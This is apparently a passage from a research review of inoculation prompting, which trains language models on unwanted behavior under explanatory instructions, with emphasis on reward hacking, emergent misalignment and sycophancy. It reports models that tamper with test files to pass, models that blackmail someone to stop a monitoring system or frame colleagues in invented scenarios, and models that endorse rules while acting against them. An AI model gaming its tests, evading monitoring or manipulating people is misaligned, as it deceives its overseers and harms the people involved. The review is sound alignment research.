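The important distinction for the explaining-away view is between a model that plays a bad character and one that has changed more deeply. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for that distinction with truth probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to separate true from false statements using a model's hidden states. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the roles of 15 historical figures and types, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and measured how it represented claims that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that an invisible ether carries light.

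The researchers used several methods to produce the roles. A detailed system prompt made the model identify as the character every time, and fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice did so 98% of the time. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, first trained the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they used bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment and measured how the model represented false claims, especially ones that denied atrocities or praised those responsible.

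The table gives the shift on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. It also shows how often models stood by a false claim when a user objected that many experts disagreed, and how often they used the claim to reason about a further question.

| Training | Shift toward "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
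| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The methods involved different claims, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the gap between playing a character and emergent misalignment remained when Sturgeon and colleagues trained both models on 7,049 examples. The model trained to speak as the mathematician Ada Lovelace stood by its false claims 3% of the time, compared with 46% for the misaligned model. Their probe shifts were +0.17 and +0.44, respectively.

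This fits the idea that training under an openly stated role can change what a model writes without much changing what it represents as true. The models in the first row learned their answers under a system prompt that named the character, and they were tested with the same prompt. The misaligned models learned bad advice without such a prompt. But Open Character Training shows that a role doesn't always keep the change shallow, because it made models defend the character's errors about as often as misaligned models defended theirs.

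None of these models had inoculation prompts, and the lack of a role is not the only difference between bad medical advice and Darwin's conversation. The probes may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds. The behavioral test has a similar weakness, because the misaligned models also stood by false claims about harmless subjects, which suggests a general tendency not to back down. Using the same probes on a model trained on bad advice with and without an evil role would be much more informative.

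### Why the studies conflict

The number of different prompts explains part of the disagreement. One fixed line gave strong protection in both Tan and colleagues' experiments and the six-model study. Protection was weaker with Grant and colleagues' ten prompts and with the six-model study's 2,500 rewordings. But in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, ordinary inoculation with 64 rewordings still protected the 120-billion-parameter model well. A larger model may be better at recognizing that differently worded instructions ask for the same thing, though nobody has tested this by varying only the model's size.

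The size of the adapter could matter too, particularly for the internal results. The six-model study used adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible. At each place where such an adapter acts, it adds

(*a* · *h*) *b*

to the output, where *h* is the input from the rest of the model, and *a* and *b* are lists of numbers fixed by training. The change always points along *b*, and the prompt can affect only its size, through *a* · *h*. An adapter of this form is almost a switch attached to a direction by construction. It has little room to represent bad advice given under orders differently from bad advice given under a fact about Iceland. Tan and colleagues used rank 32 for their experiments with names, which allows 32 directions in each place.

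Longer training may make the instruction's meaning matter less, because the model has more time to tie its answers to any regular feature of the prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports mixed results on the amount of training data, which don't settle this. Few of the studies compare instructions at several points in training, so an instruction that works at the end of one study might have failed earlier or later.

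The training prompts also differ in how far they are from the test prompts. Tan and colleagues' placebo describes a helpful assistant that writes code, which is close to how a model behaves with no system prompt, so behavior tied to that line could easily carry over to ordinary questions. A fact about mosquitoes is further away, so it makes a better cue. This might explain why the placebo failed while the facts partly worked, but not why the meaningless string failed, since that was even further from ordinary text.

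The type of training also affects how specific the instruction needs to be. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning in Wichers and colleagues' work needed instructions that described the cheating quite precisely. Answers that a model generates itself are likely to match its interpretation of a vague instruction, while answers from another source may contain many details that are hard to predict from the instruction.

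### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could use names, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment, to vary an instruction's meaning without changing its words. They could start by teaching copies of a model different things about a made-up person. One copy would learn that the person gives bad medical advice out of malice. Another would learn that the person writes the same advice for a team that trains safety filters to catch it. A third would learn that the person only talks about baking, and a fourth would learn nothing about the name. The researchers would then fine-tune every copy on the same bad advice under the same line, "You are" followed by the name.

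Before that step, they would adjust the first two copies until the line raised the probability of the bad answers equally in both, using the measure from *Anatomy of Post-Training*. The three views would then predict different results.

| What the model knows about the name | Instruction explains the answers | Less left to learn | Name is only a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes bad advice to train filters | Strongest protection | Strong protection | Some protection |
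| Gives bad advice out of malice | Weaker protection | Equally strong | The same |
| Talks about baking | None | Little or none | The same |
| Nothing | None | Little or none | The same |

Real models may combine these mechanisms, so the sizes of the differences would matter more than whether the results matched a single column. The first stage could cause some misalignment, particularly in the copy that learned about malice, so the researchers would need to test each copy before and after the second stage, both with and without the name. They would also need fresh training runs for each condition, adapters of several sizes, and both short and long training. They could then use truth probes and the misalignment direction to check whether copies that behaved equally well still differed internally.

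One more condition could test whether a model can learn to follow a line's meaning more closely. Dymkiewicz and colleagues gave their clean examples four kinds of prompt in roughly equal shares: neutral prompts, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite behavior, and direct negations that contained the whole inoculation prompt. Because the negations are paired with good answers, a model that reacts only to the shared words can't get both kinds of example right. In the experiment with names, half the copies could be trained on such examples, with the negations of some wordings held back for the test. If an unfamiliar negation still brought out the bad advice in those copies, the model would be reacting to the name even after training on examples that required it to use the rest of the sentence.

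## Must the outside cause be stated while the behavior is trained?

In the experiments with forbidden toys and prizes, an outside reason affected people's attitudes mainly if they knew it before they acted and were thinking about it at the time. An inoculation prompt meets both conditions, because it comes before every training answer. But if the prompt works by making bad behavior look acceptable, a model that already believed the behavior was acceptable might not need the prompt. A belief taught beforehand could also protect a model during later training that its developers don't control, and it could include more detail than a prompt.

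*Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs*, a proposal posted online, bases its argument on the persona selection model. AI systems that exploit flawed grading but are otherwise good rarely appear in the text that models learn from. Suppose a model gives ordinary good systems a probability of 94.9%, evil ones 5% and good ones that hack 0.1%, and that ordinary good systems never hack while the other two always do. After one hack, the probability that the system is evil is 0.05 / 0.051, or 98%. If earlier documents had raised the good hacker to 20% at the expense of the ordinary good system, that probability would be 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. An instruction to hack would instead make an ordinary good system likely to hack too, without changing the starting probabilities.

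### Documents that excuse reward hacking

Developers can try to make a model believe a claim by fine-tuning it on invented articles and reports that treat the claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that this often, but not always, produces beliefs that behave like genuine ones. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether such a belief can replace an inoculation prompt.

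Jose and Stastny had language models write about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, set in a world where researchers value reward hacking because it exposes flaws in training. One document imitates a magazine essay from 2035 about how AI developers learned to welcome systems that find loopholes. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.

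They then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A program could pass by stopping before the tests ran or by returning the expected outputs directly, and the prompt described both tricks. For comparison, they gave the original Llama the same training, with and without an instruction that presented hacking as acceptable. They did four runs per condition with the documents and five per condition without them.

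Before reinforcement learning, the documents seemed to have worked. In eleven tests, the model trained on them was more favorable to hacking than the original Llama, when asked directly and in related tasks. It stayed that way when told in the prompt that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, and after four rounds of debate with another model. It also rated hacked programs from the training runs higher, whether the researchers presented them as its own work or another model's. On average, it was more favorable to hacking than the original Llama was when its instructions allowed hacking.

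The researchers then measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model tried to draw out bad behavior. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models that learned to hack after reading the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while those that learned with neither the documents nor an instruction scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With the instruction, the original Llama learned to hack but scored about as low as models that never learned to hack.

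The table leaves out the blackmail scenario, which complicates the comparison because the documents alone raised its score from about 0 to about 0.9 before any reinforcement learning.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Learning to hack therefore raised misalignment about four times as much in the model that approved of hacking. When the researchers trained that model on a version of the problems without the loopholes, its score reached only 0.334, so most of the increase came from hacking rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The original Llama had little misalignment to prevent on this measure, so it is more striking that the documents failed than that the instruction worked.

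### Why the documents may have failed

Jose and Stastny think that documents at this scale can add a new association but can't override an old one. Llama presumably learned to connect reward hacking with bad character from a far larger body of text. To test whether documents can shape later learning at all, Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 other documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. Reinforcement learning on the programming problems made a model trained on these documents noticeably more consequentialist, but not the original Llama.

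This control shows that the documents can influence what a model learns from hacking. It doesn't establish why the first set failed, because that set also added an association between hacking and being helpful. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that the distinction between adding an association and overriding one is a simplification. They also suspect that the first documents strengthened the old association with misalignment, which would explain why the model ended up worse than without them.

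A rival explanation is that a cause protects a model only if it is present in training and absent later. Removing an instruction also removes a cue for the bad behavior, but the documents changed the model's weights, so nobody could remove their influence before the test. On this account, the belief would give no protection however deeply the model held it. But a change of prompt alone can't explain why the instruction worked. The unprotected models also trained under a long prompt about reward hacks that was absent from the misalignment tests, so the content of the removable text apparently has to be relevant too.

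Neither the explaining-away view nor the simplest less-to-learn view predicts the result. On the explaining-away view, each hack should have been weak evidence of bad character if the model really believed hacking was acceptable. The simplest less-to-learn view doesn't fit either, because the documents made the model learn to hack faster, so it seems to have had less to learn. The less-to-learn view could still be right if the documents made hacking more likely by bringing out a worse character, as the high blackmail score suggests.

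The documents may also have excused a different act from the one the model was trained to do. In the magazine essay, good AI systems find loopholes and tell their developers, whereas the trained model used them without reporting them. The model approved of actual hacked programs when asked, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since approving of a program may not affect what the model learns from writing it.

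Alternatively, documents about hacking may do harm whatever opinion they express. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open-weight models on about 70,000 documents that neither stressed nor played down a link between hacking and misalignment. Two of the four became more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Running Jose and Stastny's experiment with equally neutral documents would show how much of the harm came from the subject alone.

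Research unrelated to hacking has also found a gap between what a model endorses and what it does. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach a model that trading ships should be assigned by a fair charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored price over the charter reduced this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter about as often in conversation.

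The documents had less influence under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised training but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often mentioned the charter, sometimes quoting it, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. A belief may guide what a model learns when the examples fit more than one motive, but lose its influence when training favors something else.

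### A belief that the training prompt invokes

A belief taught beforehand can help if the training prompt refers to it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, the training prompts did this by naming a special mode. With reinforcement learning, documents about several kinds of misbehavior kept misalignment near zero in every run when the prompt no longer mentioned the mode. Documents about only one kind were less reliable, as was ordinary inoculation prompting, where misalignment spread in at least one run.

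This supports the idea that the cause must be removable, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle the matter. The second study used a different model and trained all the weights rather than just an adapter. Its documents also confined bad behavior to a mode, whereas Jose and Stastny's documents excused it in general. A direct test would use the same documents twice, once with the mode named in the training prompts and once without.

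Jose and Stastny note that larger or better-designed sets of documents might have worked. The other study suggests that more text alone may not help. In supervised fine-tuning, documents totaling 300 million tokens gave the best protection. With 1.8 billion tokens, the model gave risky advice 38% of the time, up from 26%. The researchers suspect that a model shown too many examples of misbehavior retains the behavior better than the condition attached to it. The method also did not work consistently in a smaller model of the same family. In a larger one, it reduced broad misalignment but had little effect on risky advice.

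A stated request had another advantage when the researchers rewarded the model both for dangerous advice and for following formatting rules. Adding similar rules to the test questions brought back some misalignment in models that had learned about the special mode, but had almost no effect on models trained with inoculation prompting. The researchers suggest that an explicit request for bad advice already explains the behavior, so training links it less strongly to the format.

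### Stated instructions in reinforcement learning

Cues revived less misalignment after supervised training on a model's own answers. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, so there is some reason to expect instructions to work well there. According to Jose and Stastny, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that models trained under a prompt that presented hacking as acceptable still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned. The online proposal about good hackers, however, describes these models as still somewhat misaligned.

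*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured hacking itself in a simpler task. A model must combine a few numbers to reach a target, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. The researchers can check the arithmetic separately, so they know whether a passing answer is correct or the model has tampered with the files.

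The researchers first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% cheated. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in over 96% of its answers, always by changing the test. In a separate run, the training prompts included a note describing a loophole in the test and how to use it. The model cheated almost every time during training but hardly ever once the researchers removed the note. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

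The model cheated about as often in training with the note as without it, so the benefit can't have come from practicing the hack less. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the cheating was "prompt-conditioned rather than deeply internalized". The result is strong evidence that the behavior depended on the note, but it is consistent with the cue account and with the other two views. The researchers compared only the full note with no note, so the result doesn't show whether a similar prompt would bring the cheating back. They also didn't measure broader misalignment.

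Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no clear benefit. They trained Olmo-7B, an open model, six times on programming problems with loopholes. One run had no added instruction, and the other five each had a different prompt, which asked for hacking, allowed it, discouraged it, called it misaligned or was neutral. The model learned to hack in every run. Misalignment in the blackmail and framing scenarios was highest in runs with inoculation prompts, the opposite of Anthropic's result and of Jose and Stastny's.

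This is weak evidence against inoculation, because each prompt had only one run and there was little misalignment to prevent. In the main experiments where the prompt described the hacks, even the most misaligned models had average misalignment rates of only about 4 to 6%. Golechha, Black and Bloom agreed in a reply to a comment that the low rates and wide error bars made the inoculation results hard to interpret. These six runs also penalized the model for moving away from the original model, and later experiments suggested that misalignment was somewhat higher without this penalty.

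Golechha and colleagues offer a possible reason for the low rates. A model may become broadly misaligned by going from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Some open models may not regard hacking as bad, or may have too weak a sense of themselves to draw the second conclusion. On the explaining-away view, an excuse would then have nothing to explain away. But this can't apply to open models in general, since an instruction did reduce misalignment in Llama.

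### Asking for the hack and allowing it

Jose and Stastny used two instructions that roughly match the two versions of the explaining-away view, "I was told to" and "this is acceptable here". In the first, they asked the model to hack whenever it could, explained that this would help the developers understand their training problems, and called hacking helpful and aligned. In the second, they made passing the grading script the only goal and described the task as merely a guide, so that a hack would no longer violate the assignment, but they did not ask for hacking.

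Inoculation protected the original Llama and could still work after the model was trained on the documents. But after that training, the permissive instruction was unreliable, even though it matched what the documents had taught. If regarding hacking as acceptable were enough to protect the model, the documents and the instruction together should have worked at least as well as the instruction alone. This result and the failure of the documents by themselves both count against the "acceptable here" version.

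It supports "I was told to" less clearly, because the request also gave a good reason and called the behavior aligned, and any of the three could have made the difference. Golechha and colleagues' results don't help, because the prompt that asked for hacking had the highest average misalignment, but by too small a margin to matter. The note in *Countdown-Code* doesn't fit either version well, since it explains how to cheat and says the test will pass, without ordering the model to cheat or calling cheating acceptable. Information about a loophole may be enough to make the hack itself depend on the prompt.

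A better comparison would test requesting a hack separately from excusing it. Researchers could demand a hack while calling it wrong in one instruction, and call hacking acceptable while leaving the choice to the model in another. They would need to match how often the two instructions produced hacks at the start, since an instruction that produced more might protect better for that reason alone. The wording may also need to describe the particular hack, because Jose's earlier work, cited in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that complex traits require specific inoculation prompts.

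### When an instruction starts the hacking

In reinforcement learning, an instruction can also help produce the bad answers. In many of these experiments, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. The model can't learn from a hack it never tries, and it learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score.

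Suppose that only hacks earn a reward, the model hacks with probability *p*, and it writes *n* answers per problem. The share of groups with different scores, from which it can learn, is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With eight answers, this share is 0.8% when the model hacks 0.1% of the time and 94% when it hacks 30% of the time. An instruction that raised the hacking rate from 0.1% to 30% could therefore start a habit that the model might not otherwise have learned. If the instruction raised the rate to 99.9%, the share would fall back to 0.8%, because the model would hack in nearly every answer. A moderately strong instruction might be riskier than a very strong one or none.

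The experiments support the first part of this argument. In Golechha and colleagues' work, the model learned to hack fastest under prompts that encouraged hacking, and in some of Jose and Stastny's runs without such a prompt, the model never learned to hack. Comparing only models that hacked shows whether an instruction limits the damage from hacking. Developers also need to know how often the instruction causes hacking that would not otherwise have occurred, so they should count the runs in which the model didn't hack.

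Practicing the hack can also lead a model to solve fewer problems honestly. In *Countdown-Code*, the note lowered the share of correct solutions early in training, and the share only partly recovered. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before the initial fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and about 78% of solutions were correct, the best result of any method they tried. If developers can reliably identify cheating, preventing it is better than excusing it, and they need to identify it only once, before reinforcement learning begins.

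### How far the human parallel holds

Timing alone doesn't explain why the documents failed. Children who heard an additional reason before leaving a toy alone still liked it afterward, and Llama also had its reason before it began to hack. The human results on attention fit somewhat better, because nothing in the ordinary training prompt reminded Llama that hacking was acceptable. But that prompt described reward hacks at length, which should have brought the subject to mind, and the permissive instruction was an even closer reminder. If Llama only needed a reminder of its belief, it is hard to explain why that instruction didn't work reliably.

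Rewards weakened children's interest in games even though almost none of the children later mentioned the reward. Llama, by contrast, readily produced defenses of hacking, but this did not protect it. In both cases, the learner's stated reason for an act is a poor guide, so asking a model whether the behavior is acceptable can't establish that it is inoculated. Developers have to train it on the behavior and test what else changes.

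## Can an outside cause undo a trait, and does it spare wanted ones?

Children who already enjoyed drawing drew less after working for a promised prize. If training instructions affected models in the same way, developers could use them to weaken bad behavior a model had already learned, but might weaken good behavior too. So far, instructions have done little to remove an established trait unless the training answers were also better than the model's usual behavior. They can weaken wanted traits, though developers can limit this by choosing which examples include the instruction.

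### Lowering a trait the model already has

Inoculation prompts barely affected Qwen2.5-7B once it had fully learned to be evil, but other researchers have reported that similar training lowered an existing trait. Grant and colleagues attributed the conflict mainly to the number of prompts. Their main experiments used three, while earlier work had typically used one. In a mildly evil model, three prompts did no better than further training without a prompt, and only single prompts brought a modest reduction. In two models whose earlier training had been shallower, single prompts lowered the evil score by 8.7 and 10.4 points more than further training alone did. Steering lowered it by 28 to 31 points more in all three models. Single prompts may have lowered the score partly because the model tied the evil behavior to the prompt, since one fixed line makes a better cue than several.

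Steering comes closer to what happened to the children, at least inside the model. After Grant and colleagues trained a normal model on evil answers with steering, its hidden states were less far along the evil direction than the original model's, while an inoculated model's were slightly further along. But the steered model gave more evil answers than the original, so its behavior had not fallen below the starting level.

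Recontextualization changes the answers as well as the prompt. Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and colleagues proposed it in 2025 to reduce reward hacking without fixing the flawed grading. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages the bad behavior, and developers then train it on those answers under a prompt that allows or requests the behavior.

This should have a larger effect because, in the equation from Wichers and colleagues, training closes the gap between the training answers and what the prompt already elicits. Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 for flattery on ordinary prompts, 80 when told to flatter and 15 when told not to.

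| Training answers | Training prompt | Change that training calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering (80) | Asks for flattery | 0 |
| Restrained (15) | Ordinary | −25 |
| Restrained (15) | Asks for flattery | −65 |

The first row is inoculation, which leaves the model at 40. The last row is recontextualization, which would remove the flattery entirely if the whole change carried over to ordinary prompts. Both rows use the same instruction, so the difference comes from the answers.

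A result from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) fits this pattern. They tried to reduce harmful behavior in Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in invented scenarios. They trained it on good answers to similar scenarios and tried adding different instructions, including one to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They note that adding this instruction before very good answers lowered misalignment by more, because the instruction alone makes misbehavior more likely.

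The explaining-away view predicts this only with the extra assumption that decent assistants resist orders to misbehave better than bad ones do. If such an order made every assistant ten times less likely to give a good answer, a good answer under the order would be exactly as informative about the assistant as one without it. The assumption is plausible, and Kelley described a similar inference in people, which he called augmentation, where an act is taken as stronger evidence about the person when something stood in its way.

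### Why removing a bad answer does not supply a good one

Weakening a bad habit is enough if ordinary behavior takes its place. Sycophancy is harder to fix, because a model that stops agreeing with a mistaken user still has to give the right answer. Wichers and colleagues trained a model only on arithmetic examples in which the user was right, then counted how often it agreed with users who were wrong. Fewer agreements could mean that the model corrected the user or that it avoided the question.

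*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, a 2026 conference paper, separates these outcomes. The researchers rebuilt the arithmetic test so a model could not do well by learning a shortcut. They tried 16 inoculation prompts in each of two positions, with four training runs per combination. Instructions placed after the user's message reduced agreement with false answers the most, by 20.9 percentage points on average and by 55.3 points for the best prompt.

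But in every condition, fewer than 0.6% of responses gave a real correction. Instead, some responses refused the task or contained no usable answer. Others appeared to disagree but kept the user's false number or reasoning, or never committed to an answer. These substitutes appeared whenever agreement fell by at least 10 points compared with training without an instruction. How strongly a prompt elicited agreement before training only weakly predicted its effect, so developers could not have relied on that measure to choose a prompt.

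The probabilities of a model's possible responses must add up to one, so making agreement less likely makes other responses more likely, though not necessarily the correct one. Suppose a model agrees with a wrong user 60% of the time, evades 39.6% of the time and corrects the user 0.4% of the time. If inoculation reduces agreement to 40% and the other responses keep their proportions, evasions rise to 59.4% and corrections to only 0.6%.

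Every user in Wichers and colleagues' training examples is right, so no answer shows the model how to reject a false claim and work out the true one. An instruction can reduce how much a model learns from examples of agreement, but it can't add examples of disagreement. The low correction rates therefore don't show that inoculation damaged the model's ability to correct people. They may also reflect weak arithmetic, which would limit corrections even from a model with no tendency to agree with users.

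A small experiment posted online had a better result with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Ordinary fine-tuning made it agree with wrong users 52.2% of the time. Training with an instruction to praise users and agree with them regardless reduced this to 5.2%. The inoculated model disputed correct users 14.7% of the time, close to the original model's 13.2%, so it had not simply learned to contradict people. However, the agreement rate excludes responses without a verdict, so it would miss some of the evasions that *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found.

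The same experiment tested a way to undo the habit after the model had learned it. The researchers interrupted the flattering model's exchanges, asked what should matter in the situation and trained the model only on its answers to that question. After this reflection training, agreement with wrong users fell to 1.8%, but the model now disputed correct users 54.3% of the time. The old habit was also harder to bring back. When told to always agree with the user, the model agreed with wrong ones 37.4% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the inoculated model. These results come from a single training run on one arithmetic task.

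### Which examples should carry the instruction

An inoculation prompt can also suppress a habit it doesn't mention, as happened with capital letters in Riché and Warncke's reruns. Putting the instruction only on the bad examples can reduce this side effect. In another online experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on answers written all in capitals, half of them malicious. An evil instruction suppressed the malice equally well whether it preceded every example or only the malicious ones, but the model kept more of the capitals when it preceded only the malicious ones. When the wanted habit was citing sources, the placement made almost no difference. Some habits may be easier to suppress by accident than others, though the experimenters trained only one model per condition.

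Dymkiewicz and colleagues turned this idea into a method called stratified inoculation, which the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published in 2026. The method repeats clean examples under varied prompts, which made unwanted behavior less likely to return when a cue was present.

A classifier picks out the examples that almost certainly show only the wanted trait. All other examples, including doubtful ones, keep the instruction. In the main version, 250 clean examples, each repeated about five times, fill 1,250 of the 5,000 places in the training data.

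Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured the effects of these steps separately. Giving all the clean examples one neutral prompt restored much of the wanted trait, but only modestly reduced how often the unwanted trait appeared when nobody had asked for it. Using several kinds of prompt reduced it further. They also repeated clean examples with different prompts, which may have helped the model treat the same answer as suitable in many settings.

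Even when only 1% of the data consisted of distinct clean examples, repeating them substantially reduced unwanted behavior under prompts that didn't request it. With 5%, the method worked as well as it did with many more distinct clean examples. Repetition did not reliably strengthen the wanted trait, however, which required more distinct examples. A model may need only a few clean examples to learn where unwanted behavior doesn't belong, but more varied ones to learn a skill or style.

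The method also reduced emergent misalignment more than standard inoculation did in the two settings with harmful advice. It brought the rate close to the original model's for extreme sports, but the improvement was smaller for risky financial advice.

Classifiers make mistakes, so Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some examples. Treating bad examples as clean quickly brought back the unwanted trait, under neutral prompts and others that did not request it. The opposite error, treating clean examples as bad, did little harm, even though the same error rate affected three times as many places in the training data. This second error also weakened the instruction as a trigger, because good answers sometimes followed it in training.

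This difference determines how sure developers should be before they leave the instruction off. Let *p* be the probability that an example is bad, *L* the harm from leaving the instruction off a bad example and *c* the harm from adding it to a clean one. Leaving it off is worthwhile only if

*p* < *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If the first mistake does twenty times as much harm as the second, the classifier has to put the probability that an example is clean above 95%. The actual ratio will depend on the data. The mislabeling was also random, while a real classifier may repeatedly miss the same subtle kind of bad answer, which could do more harm than scattered mistakes. The researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning with traits they could cleanly separate.

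### Explaining the context of all training data

*Inoculate Everything*, posted online a few days before the stratified method, proposes the opposite approach, in which developers attach an explanation to everything a model learns from, including pretraining text and reinforcement learning tasks. A web page might come after "Complete this untrusted pretraining document", and a programming task after a warning that its grading may be flawed. The model could then learn how people and programs behave without taking that behavior as a guide to its own. The proposal compares this to people who know why sugary food feels rewarding and can therefore decide not to live on it.

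A special marker would separate the explanation from the rest of the text. Only the developer could insert it, so the model could learn to trust what came before the marker and treat everything after it with more caution.

The best argument for the proposal is that developers often don't know which examples are bad. They can describe their uncertainty even when they can't label each answer, and the stratified experiments suggest that an unnecessary instruction does little harm. An explanation can also resolve ambiguity. Searching for security holes may be legitimate research or preparation for a crime, and the right answer depends on context that training examples often omit.

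The proposal includes several objections to its own approach. If the explanations are all alike, the model may memorize them without applying them. If most answers in one kind of task are bad, the model may learn to give bad answers there, whatever the explanation says. Describing the grader in detail could teach the model to please the grader. And a model that readily changes its behavior to match a description could do harm if someone supplied the wrong description.

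The two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither approach relies on one instruction for all data, so *Inoculate Everything* is partly right to reply that confident labels are simply more context for an explanation to include, and that the stratified method is a richer form of the same idea. But the approaches differ on what clean examples should look like. Dymkiewicz and colleagues give them several kinds of system prompt, from neutral lines to negations of the instruction, none of which explains where the example came from. If every clean example instead comes with an explanation from the developer, the model may behave well only when a similar explanation is present.

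That could be acceptable for a company that controls every prompt its model receives, since it can always add the explanation, but it would be a serious weakness in a model whose weights anyone can download. The stratified method also has experimental support, while the proposal has none, so developers with even a small set of reliable clean examples have more reason to use the stratified method. The proposal may be more useful for the large amounts of text that nobody can sort with confidence.

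### Good conduct trained under an order

Developers also use instructions to ask for good behavior. If an outside cause weakens what a model learns, a model trained on honest answers with an instruction to be honest might be less honest when the instruction is removed than a model trained on the same answers without it. No published study appears to have tested this directly for traits like honesty.

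There is evidence for simpler habits. Tan and colleagues' instruction to speak Spanish kept GPT-4.1 from learning to answer in Spanish. The result didn't depend on Spanish being unwanted, so the instruction would also have blocked the habit for a developer who wanted it. But the instruction only kept the model from learning a new habit. The experiment doesn't show whether an order to be honest could make an already honest model less honest, as the prize reduced drawing.

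If ordering a behavior during training weakens learning of it, ordering the opposite might strengthen it. The line about stopping at nothing supports this, since it made training on good answers more effective, but experiments with languages do not. When researchers trained a Mistral model on a mixture of languages and told it never to speak Spanish, it learned less Spanish, much as it did when told to speak Spanish. One possible reason is that the prohibition named the behavior in the training answers, and words such as "never" often have little effect on models. By contrast, the line about stopping at nothing called for bad conduct without naming the good conduct that followed.

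A good reason made people more likely to continue a dull task on their own, and *Teaching Claude Why* offers some evidence that reasons help models too. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 answers in which an assistant passed up a chance to do something harmful. This only lowered misalignment in similar scenarios from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers under instructions about honesty, openness and respect for human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. Training on the answers generated with the best instructions lowered misalignment to about 3%.

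Both sets of answers avoided the harmful act, so the improvement can't have come from the choice itself. The new answers more often explained the choice in terms of ethics and values, but they may also have been better in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of giving reasons. A later test found a larger effect but has the same limitation. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. This training used about a tenth as much text as the first set and worked as well as their best training on the harmful scenarios. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's published principles for the model, misalignment was 19%, compared with about 1% when they included it.

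The advice also seemed to carry over to less familiar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose training made more use of explanations and descriptions of good character. The two models differ in many other ways, but the result suggests that good behavior in familiar tests may not mean a model has internalized it.

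Documents and stories about AI systems with good character also helped, lowering the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The documents that failed to make reward hacking harmless were written to excuse an act that training then rewarded, whereas Anthropic's described conduct that the later training also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in tasks that reward it. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, so the models had not fully adopted the character they could describe.

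The comparison with people is also inexact because the reasons appeared in different places. In the 1994 study, the experimenter gave the reason and the students did the task. In Anthropic's experiments, the reason was part of the training answer and the instruction that had produced it was removed, so the model had to learn to give the reason itself. On the less-to-learn view, the model would have learned less if developers had left the instruction in place, because the instruction would already have made both the good act and its explanation likely. That view also implies that a reason that helps in the answer may not help in the prompt, however persuasive it is.

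Researchers could test this by training four copies of a model on the same good answers. The first copy would have no added instruction, the second a bare order to behave well, the third an order with a reason, and the fourth the line about stopping at nothing. Before training, the researchers would need to measure how likely the answers were under each prompt, so that they could separate the effect of the reason from the effect of a smaller training error. After training, they would remove the prompts and test the copies in unfamiliar situations where bad conduct would help the model reach its goal. A model that reasons before it answers might also supply its own outside reason for complying, which could weaken what it learns from good answers even if the developers gave it no order.
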